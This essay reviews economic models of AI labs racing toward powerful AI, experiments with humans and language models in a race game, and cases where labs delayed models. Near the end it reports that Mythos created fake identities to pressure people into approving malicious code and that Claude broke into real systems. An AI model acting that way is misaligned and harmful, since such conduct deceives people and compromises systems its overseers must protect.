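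Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round. This held in every version of the analysis. Players who were ahead took fewer risks, which is the effect in the paper's title, but that result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for their first move. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment. For now, it is modest evidence that people respond more to a rival's recklessness than to the size of the danger.

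### Three labs and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the race with a danger that changes over time. In its model, three labs advance from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Each lab puts 5% of its computing into safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. The more computing a lab puts into capability research, the sooner it reaches the more advanced AI.

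Safety knowledge grows over time and lowers the hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not happened yet. Some of the danger comes from each new step in capability, and some from each month spent at a dangerous level. Slower labs know more about safety when they take each step, but they spend longer at dangerous levels. At racing speed, the extra knowledge from one more month would raise the chance of survival by about 10.8% in relative terms, while the longer exposure would lower it by about 2.6%. The net gain of a little over 8% would raise a 25% chance of survival to about 27%.

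A lab may have good reason to wait, but it also gains by arriving a month earlier. At an interest rate of 3% a year, getting its profits a month sooner adds 0.25% to the lab's expected value. Half of the industry's eventual value is a prize for commercial leadership, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning it. Each month gained on its rivals therefore adds another 2.5% to the lab's expected value, for a total of 2.75%.

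Labs race because a disaster would ruin all three of them, but each counts only its own third of the loss. A lab that counted the whole loss would keep slowing down until another month of delay was worth only 2.75% to the industry. Because it counts only a third, it won't wait unless another month is worth three times that, or 8.25%. Under a common rule, no lab gains on the others and the whole loss counts, so the labs keep slowing down until another month is worth just 0.25%.

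| | What another month must be worth | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Race without a contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the harm it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The transition takes 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. If the labs followed the common rule and each put 25% of its computing into safety, the chance of disaster would fall to about 4%.

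The common rule nearly stops capability research. Progress continues mainly because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. A government might not tolerate a delay of more than four years, so Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months. That rule leaves a 47% chance of disaster, which is still 28 percentage points lower than in the race.

### Is the prize or the shared danger to blame?

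Removing the contest for the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) that a common rule would remove. But if each lab already counted all the harm it causes, the chance of disaster would be 33%, and removing the contest would bring it down to 6%. Measured this way, the contest accounts for only 27 of the 69 points, or 39%.

Both figures are correct. The effects of the contest and the hazard externality multiply, because a lab that bears only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%.

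The contest accounts for less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of disaster at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes the contest first, 20% if Gan removes it second, and 44% on average. In this case, the common rule would lower the chance of disaster from 25% to about 4%.

### What happens when more labs join

In Gan's model, two labs would devote 11% of their computing to capability research and face a 53% chance of disaster. With three labs, these figures rise to 50% and 75%. With four or five, the labs put everything except their safety budget into capability research, and the chance of disaster reaches 81%. Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces each one's share of any loss.

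These figures are for the case where the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down in response, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one up to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a firm that leaves the race will still suffer from a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to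 be the one that wins."

In this model, extra computing power always speeds up AGI. It also makes the result safer when there are few firms, because they use enough of it for safety, but more dangerous when there are many. By this logic, regulators should worry less about a merger of two labs than they would in most industries, though a merger would also concentrate power and could raise prices.

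### One careful lab, open publication and audits

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the common rule's pace on its own, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

An 18-point fall is small only compared with the fall under the common rule. About 14 of those points would remain even if the rivals didn't slow down at all, because the careful lab would no longer be adding its own third of the danger. So a lab that slows down alone does achieve something, contrary to what is often claimed. The claim would be right if the other labs took over the careful lab's computers and researchers and used them to add the same danger, but Gan's model doesn't allow for this. However, the careful lab would arrive more than three years after its rivals, and its odds against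 either of them for the prize would be less than 1 to 20.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up the whole industry equally, so the lab would weigh the danger it added against its own gain just as the industry would. The labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without one.

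Gan presents this as an ideal case. A lab that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and a lab that kept some research secret would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign competitors could read the findings too. The model also omits criminals, who might use the findings to cause harm that wouldn't otherwise occur.

Gan is unimpressed by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab would still gain as much from getting ahead. If the Accord led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset some of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster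 racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the improvement.

A fall of 21 points would still be worthwhile. Gan's prediction that the Accord won't slow the race also follows almost directly from modeling audits as a way to increase safety work. Gan's model omits the possibility that an auditor could slow a lab down by persuading it to hold back a dangerous AI model.

### What Gan assumed

Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research and then chose a contest strong enough to make them do so. The result therefore can't show that the real contest is that strong. If the contest were half as strong as the one Gan chose, the labs would spend only 8% of their computing on research, the transition would take 29 months, and the chance of disaster would be 49%.

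The 75% chance of disaster at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group put the chance at 40% if labs had to make a convincing case that their systems were safe, and Gan assumed that a 12-month pause for safety work would have the same effect. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the growth in computing and the interest rate. In surveys, AI researchers give much lower chances of disaster, with medians of 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed race.

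The model does not fit every plausible case. If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would go faster than 50% even with no prize to win, so no level of competition makes them choose 50%. People who think a disaster is that unlikely therefore don't need competition to explain why labs hurry.

The model also fails to produce the assumed 50% if the transition at full speed takes less than about 13 months. That is a problem because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the transition run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the original strength of the contest and shortens the transition to 9 or 12 months, the labs race at the maximum of 95%. Competition still makes labs hurry, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

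Finally, Gan assumes that each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole transition, but real labs can respond when a rival pulls ahead or has an accident. Gan also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the transition, which could speed them up or slow them down.

### When waiting seems to have no value

In Gan's model, the danger deters a lab at least somewhat because the lab's own speed adds to it, but the shared disaster in Tan's winner-takes-all race doesn't deter any lab.

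Suppose two labs are competing to launch a powerful AI that would be worth $500 billion to whichever launched it first. Launching costs $100 billion and carries a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost each lab $2,000 billion. If the leader launches, its expected return is 0.8 × $500 billion − 0.2 × $2,000 billion − $100 billion, a loss of $100 billion. If it waits and its rival launches, it faces the same 20% chance of disaster but can't win anything, so it expects to lose $400 billion. It therefore launches, even though it expects to lose money.

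If the disaster were five times as bad, the leader would expect to lose $1,700 billion and the follower $2,000 billion. Launching would still be $300 billion better than waiting, because the cost of the disaster is the same for the leader and the follower. Tan calls the range of cases in which rivals launch at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

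A lab that thinks it is safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it puts the chance of disaster at 15% for its own AI and 25% for the rival's, then in the first example launching is $525 billion better than waiting. With the larger disaster, the advantage grows to $1,325 billion, so the worse such a lab expects a disaster to be, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each presented their company as a safer alternative to someone else.

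The argument depends on the rival launching now if the lab doesn't. If both waited, each would get zero, which is better than losing $100 billion. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that rivals won't stop. He contrasts this with a RAND model in which players decide before the race starts and can agree to hold back. Waiting would also be valuable if it gave the rival time to make its AI safer, because the lab's choice would then affect the danger.

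### Is second place worth nothing?

Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If whoever came second got 40% of the market instead, the leader in the original example would expect to lose $260 billion and the follower $240 billion, so each would prefer the other to go first. The incentive to launch early disappears once second place is worth 37.5% of the market. At about 44%, by Tan's formula, the rivals would wait until a launch was worthwhile for the two of them together.

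In today's AI market, the company in second place still earns a large share of the revenue. OpenAI earned roughly 37% of its combined revenue with Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, and several smaller competitors also have paying customers. Tan, however, is describing a later stage, when the first country to build AGI would dominate the others economically and militarily. A company that built AGI first would still be subject to its government, which might not let it keep all the gains.

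Recursive self-improvement is the most plausible way for second place to become worthless, because it could stretch a three-month lead to six months and then a year. If rivals could copy the leader's methods or hire its researchers, the lead would shrink instead. Nobody has yet seen which effect is stronger once AI can improve itself.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what they would gain by racing, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. Racing can therefore create the threat that was supposed to justify it. The experiment with pairs of players fits this argument, since people took more risks after their opponents did.

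Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, still doubts that going fast is good even for a selfish competitor, but admits that this doubt is hard to maintain when everyone is visibly racing. However, people's behavior shows only what they think the prize is, and they may be wrong. The same doubt applies to Gan's choice of a prize contest that makes racing worthwhile.

Labs could also choose to make second place more valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues with a pledge to share the prize. Suppose every team pledges to give half of its winnings to good causes, and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. The pledge would lower an enmity of 1 to 0.625. A leader half a point ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 20%.

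## Can rival labs hold back without being forced to?

A pledge to share the winnings works only if labs sign it. Labs might also hold back without a pledge or law if each expects its rivals to do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and try to explain the difficulty. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), they use a fuller model to ask when two labs that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without being forced to.

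### How the model works

Each lab chooses how fast to develop AI, anywhere from a standstill to full speed, and can change its speed at any moment. A safety threshold marks the highest capability that is currently safe. It rises at a constant rate, *g*, as safety research advances. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a lab going at full speed.

A disaster can't happen while both labs are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced lab is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both labs' profits. The risk of disaster can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. Even if the labs stop development, the AI they have already built stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

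A lab's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

α measures how much a lab gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both labs earn more when both advance equally. The labs discount future profits at a rate *r* and ignore any harm to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if labs counted some of that harm.

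In this model, pacing in its simplest form means advancing at speed *g*, so that capability stays exactly on the threshold.

### What happens when a rival breaks away

Under the pacing strategy, labs that are level with each other race to the threshold if they are below it, then move along it together. If they are above it, they stop until it catches up. But if the threshold is too far behind for waiting to be worthwhile, they race.

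When one lab pulls ahead, the other races until it has caught up. Given that response, the leader's best option may be to slow down immediately and let the rival catch up, to race a little further before waiting, or to race forever. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, racing a little further before waiting is never the best option.

The prospect of being chased discourages a lab from breaking away. If it speeds up, its rival does too, so it takes on the full danger of a race and gains almost no lead. But if the leader waits for its rival to catch up, the two can go back to moving at the same pace.

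### Low, middle and high hazard

Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a lab's own profit at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%. (These numbers are invented.) If both labs race, each one's profit grows by 10% a year. If both pace and *g* is 0.5, it grows by 5%. With a discount rate of 15%, pacing together forever is worth

1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

times a lab's current annual profit. The hazard works like an extra discount rate, so racing together is worth

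1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10 + hazard) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + hazard).

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Chance of disaster within 10 years if both race | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 5% | 39% | 10 | 10 | Both |
| 8% | 55% | 7.7 | 10 | Both |
| 12% | 70% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

The two value columns compare outcomes in which both labs do the same thing, so they don't show whether a lab would keep pacing when it could do something else. It would do so only if the strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its behavior alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the pacing strategy is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 5% in this example. Always racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α, or 10%.

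Below 5%, a lab can get at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival can't develop faster than full speed, so the danger is never greater than in a joint race, and if the rival goes slower, the racing lab earns more. When racing is worth 14.3 and pacing 10, no promise or threat will keep a lab at the threshold forever.

When the hazard is between 5% and 10%, each lab wants to do what the other does. A lab that slows down while level with a racing rival doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival still pushes the frontier forward. A lab that is already ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only while its lead lasts. Each year of slowing down costs the leader about 10% of its later profits. At a hazard of 8%, that loss outweighs the danger it avoids, so the leader would slow down if its rival did too, but not alone.

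Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing even if its rival never does, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. The pacing strategy still is, although the proof doesn't rule out every other equilibrium in which labs take risks.

The two cutoffs differ because a lab loses less by slowing when its rival slows too. It gives up the same growth as it would if it slowed alone, but it faces a weaker rival.

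In this example, labs would rather race even at a hazard just under 5%, which gives nearly a 39% chance of disaster within a decade. Labs acting in their own interest can therefore start holding back only when the danger has reached a level most people would find intolerable. Faster safety research helps by reducing what labs give up when they keep to the threshold. If *g* were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, and a hazard of 8% would be enough to rule out always racing.

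Labs can also start pacing too late. At a hazard of 8%, the model's formulas imply that two level labs would wait up to about 2.3 years for the threshold to catch up with them. If it would take longer than that, they would race forever, even though both would have kept pacing if they had started at the threshold.

### Why expectations matter

When both strategies are equilibria, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a lab on the threshold has a small lead and considers letting its rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival paces once they are level, the same formulas give the leader about 7% more. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival has more than about a one-in-six chance of pacing.

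A lab that trusts its rival to pace wants to pace too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race anyway. Public support for pacing is therefore more useful here, and the September endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis could have helped, even though none of them committed to a speed. But a statement changes expectations only if rivals believe it, and a lab that planned to race might say the same thing to slow the others down.

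Labs could also deter one another by threatening to race forever if a rival ever stops pacing. The threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then a lab's best response to a rival that races. It can sustain pacing whenever both labs prefer pacing together to racing together. But relying on it is dangerous, because one misunderstanding would start a permanent race.

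Fudenberg and Koh's July model covers trust in more detail. In it, a lab that stops can never restart, and only further development creates danger, so the danger ends once both labs have stopped. Each lab worries that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, even two sensible labs race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, they are very unlikely to race forever.

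Faster news about a rival's decisions doesn't always help in this model. A lab that stops first benefits if its rival finds out sooner and stops as well. But with fast news, a lab also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both labs wait for that, neither stops. In the paper's numerical example, each lab thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is sensible. If the unit of time is a year, the labs can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, and one will stop first when it takes less than about 7 months. Between 7 and 28 months, neither approach works. The example assumes a hazard high enough that one year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, so these periods don't show how quickly real labs would need to detect a slowdown.

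### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh extend the September model to account for labs using models internally before release. In the extension, each lab sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, so a lab that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival responds. With *g* at 0.5, a year of hidden racing produces a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development. The rival may start racing when it finds out, but it can't close the gap because the cheater is already at full speed.

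The length of delay that restraint can survive depends on how much a lead is worth. The table applies the paper's formula to the earlier example at a hazard of 8%, and only the strength of the rivalry changes from row to row. Profits grow by 10% a year if both labs race, so pacing is worth 10 and racing 7.7 throughout.

| Gain from own progress (α) | Loss from rival's progress (β) | Longest delay at which labs can sustain pacing |
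|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8.2 years |
| 60% | 50% | 1.1 years |
| 110% | 100% | 6 to 7 months |

Secrecy hardly matters at this hazard when a rival's progress does little damage, but when customers move quickly to whichever lab has the best model, hiding progress for several months can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Labs can also tolerate less delay in discovering cheating when the hazard is closer to the 5% cutoff. At 5.2%, even the labs in the first row could tolerate only about five months.

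If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, labs can sustain pacing no matter how long the delay is. But this part of the paper uses a weaker notion of equilibrium, under which two labs that both expect a race can also end up racing, no matter how high the hazard is.

The model assumes that an AI system is dangerous only after its release. The Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test, shows that this isn't always true. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, secret racing is riskier for the cheater and perhaps a little less tempting. But then the public is also in danger before the rival lab can respond.

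Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing a lab's internal progress before release. If verification worked, rivals would learn of that progress sooner, which would make cheating less profitable. An evaluator who checked a lab's safety work but didn't tell rivals about its progress would not have this effect.

### When one lab thinks the danger is small

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both labs know the hazard. Suppose instead that Lab A thinks it is 8% a year and Lab B thinks it is 2%. Lab B then expects 14.3 from racing and 10 from pacing. It can secure the 14.3 whatever Lab A does, so no threat from Lab A will make it pace.

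If Lab A then slowed down while the labs were level, it would lose customers without making a disaster any less likely. So it races too and, by its own estimate, gets 7.7 instead of the 10 it could have had. One optimistic lab is enough to start a race between two, even if the other is seriously worried.

Leaving antitrust law aside, no payment from Lab A to Lab B for slowing down would satisfy both labs. Pacing together is worth 2.3 more to Lab A than racing together, but Lab B would want at least 4.3 to make up for what it thinks it would lose. If Lab B put the hazard at 4%, it would value racing at 11.1 and need only 1.1, which Lab A could afford.

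Evidence about the danger can therefore give both labs a reason to pace when threats can't. A test that raised Lab B's estimate from 2% to 8% would do so, though each lab would still have to expect the other to pace. But a shared estimate helps only if it is high enough. If the same test convinced both labs that the hazard was 4%, both would choose to race, even though a 4% hazard implies about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years.

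### More labs, and safety that somebody has to pay for

The September model has only two labs, while the real race has at least five. Extra labs don't always prevent restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, the same reasoning limits how far any number of labs will go, provided each lab sees immediately when a rival stops. But Gan finds that each added lab increases the danger.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) simulates races among populations of up to about a thousand developers who copy successful competitors. The outcome was nearly the same whether every developer competed with all the others or each competed with the same small number of neighbors. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much less common under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues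 suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a small number of participants. This may be true of the many companies that build products with AI. But the frontier labs nearly all compete directly with one another, and that arrangement did not make unsafe development less common in the simulations.

A more serious simplification is that the safety threshold in the September model rises at a known speed, whatever the labs do. In reality, someone has to do the safety research, and no one knows in advance how far a given amount of it will raise the threshold. If safety research raised the threshold only a fifth as fast as racing raises capability, pacing would be worth 7.7 instead of 10, which is no better than racing when the hazard is 8%.

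*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this uncertainty for regulators who want to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of any delay to development. To stay under the risk cap, labs need a minimum amount of safety knowledge by the deadline. A regulator can guarantee both limits only if it knows that safety research will be productive enough to supply that knowledge in time. Labs that promised each other to pace development for, say, at most a year would face the same problem, because at the end of the year they might have to choose between waiting longer and going ahead without the knowledge they needed.

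Labs also have an incentive to let somebody else pay for safety research. In the September model, a higher threshold protects both labs equally. If one lab had to fund the research and published the results, its rival would get the same protection for free and could spend the money it saved on capabilities. Two labs might therefore agree to stay at the threshold and still spend too little on raising it.

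### What people did in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment gives some idea of whether people behave like the labs in these models. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

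Players also earned a small amount each round. If both played safe, each got 1 unit, and if both played unsafe, each got 2. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The risk of a setback depended on the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe.

In a nine-round game, the expected length, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would average 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the two riskier versions, players would do much better if both were careful. But a single unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who never made one. That move would carry only a ninth of the maximum risk, so even in the 90% version the player who made it could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

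After the first round, players made unsafe moves 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The researchers added the 10% version later, so the drop from 64% to 56% doesn't test one of their original predictions. Their evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, predicted much larger differences at its main settings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs those predictions as unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time. People were more careful than predicted when the risk was low and far more reckless when it was high. A version of the model with much more randomness fitted their behavior better.

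A player's odds of making an unsafe move roughly doubled after the opponent made one. Labs might behave this way if each one's choice depended on what it expected from the other. But in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and just missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link as causal, because each move also depended on everything that had happened before.

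The experiment also left out the shared risk of disaster that makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the game had no safety threshold. The results are therefore some evidence of how people react to a reckless rival, but not of whether fear of shared ruin would hold them back. The £2 prize was also small compared with control of an industry.

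### What language models did in the same game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, mostly against copies of themselves. A computer program applied the rules and kept score. The comparison covers the first five rounds and uses 60 records of play for each model.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
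| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

These averages combine models that played very differently. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk, while Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of play into 11 common patterns. Human players showed all 11, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A simulation that used one model for every lab would therefore miss much of the variety in human behavior.

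Adding players did not steadily increase the rate of unsafe moves. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when another lab joins a race.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time. In a separate test, its choices could change when letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", even though the rules stayed the same.

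Telling models that they represented a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised their share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. If a lab asked one of these models whether to race, the answer might mostly reflect the attitude to risk in the lab's prompt.

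## What have labs done when slowing down was costly?

The labs' own record can show what a company does with billions of dollars at stake, which a £2 prize can't. Labs have held back a finished model or stopped training one several times since 2019, and there is usually some evidence of what the lab lost and what a rival did next.

### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing English, but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

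The nine-month delay of GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost nothing in sales, because it had no product yet. The delay also didn't stop two computer science graduates from releasing their own copy in August, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. According to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, by 2026 Altman considered the caution over GPT-2 a "misplaced worry" and said OpenAI would deploy its systems and learn from the results.

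Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first Claude that spring but kept it for safety research, partly because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and did not release it until March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had hurried, partly because it feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

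Nobody knows how many of those users Anthropic could have won. It was a small company with little computing power, and an early Claude might not have caught on. But it gave up the chance to be first, and its restraint delayed popular chatbots by a few months at most.

### Frameworks that make allowance for rivals

A lab can try to commit to slowing down before a rival gives it a reason not to. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Such promises are harder to keep in a race. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their policies to take competition into account.

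OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce that it is lowering them and keep them stronger than the other developer's.

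Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 60% would do little extra harm, because criminals will use the rival's model anyway. If every lab reasoned this way, none would be much safer than the least careful one. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception, in a footnote, since October 2024.

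In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. TIME reported at the time that under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

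This is more honest than a promise Anthropic no longer expected to keep. But it offers no protection when two labs are evenly matched, which is when corner-cutting is worst in most of the economic models. The company also decides for itself whether it is ahead.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Less than two months later, Anthropic limited its new model Mythos to selected organizations. The company has since had more reason for caution. The UK's AI Security Institute said Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code, according to an August news report on the website of Representative Lieu's office (2026).

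OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example. Later in April it launched GPT-5.5, its most powerful model at the time, and Altman made his remark about GPT-2 the next week.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much by withholding its best model from most customers. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while the model was being withheld. It might have grown faster with a general release, but it was short of computing power, and a large new model would have needed the same chips as its existing products. Anthropic could therefore have had a commercial reason to limit access as well as a safety reason. The case is good evidence that a lab can hold back a model and still do well, but weaker evidence that a lab will hold one back when that means losing a lot of revenue.

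### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first halt of 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face. On July 20 the company shut down the service that ran its models' code during training, and later restored it with tight restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued but the largest planned run stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on August 28, more than five weeks after the shutdown.

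By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, its next flagship model, could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a human guiding each step. OpenAI's framework calls this level "Critical", and none of the company's earlier models had reached it. OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments and delayed its release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the risk of cyberattacks.

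OpenAI tightened its safeguards rather than try to use the exception in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total in dollars, but estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI will keep paying for this after the pause ends, and a rival that monitors its models less closely will not have the same expense.

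Anthropic did not pause in return. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three weeks later, it disclosed a fourth case in which Claude had broken into a real system. The break-in happened in January, so Anthropic's safeguards may have improved in the meantime. But its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed the case, so Anthropic had less reason for confidence in August than it thought. 凤凰网 reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records.

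### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives rare figures for what happens inside a lab when it restricts a model. In the week after August 7, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out the relative amounts. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing before the restrictions, the figures come to roughly this:

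| | Before August 7 | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%. Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing, and most of what they lost went to other research.

Even the 59.2% is hard to interpret. OpenAI notes that from July 20 to August 6, most of Astra's computing went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, so the fall is not a 59.2% cut in work on making Astra more capable, and some of the lost work may have been safety testing. But the figure also leaves out part of the slowdown, because Astra's computing had already dropped in July, and it covers just one week.

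The shift probably made research safer, since it moved work away from the model OpenAI was most worried about. OpenAI also gave up less by holding back, because the chips did not sit idle. But the shift can't have slowed OpenAI's overall research much, unless the other experiments were far less useful. Dean and Larsen had proposed that labs slow down by moving computing from research to customers, but OpenAI kept it within research. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that discussions of pace should also cover what labs do with the computing that a restriction frees.

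### Astra comes out ahead

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company began releasing Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations and then, over the following days, to paying customers. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* that OpenAI said the model had overtaken Anthropic's. After a delay of several weeks, OpenAI was in a better competitive position than before.

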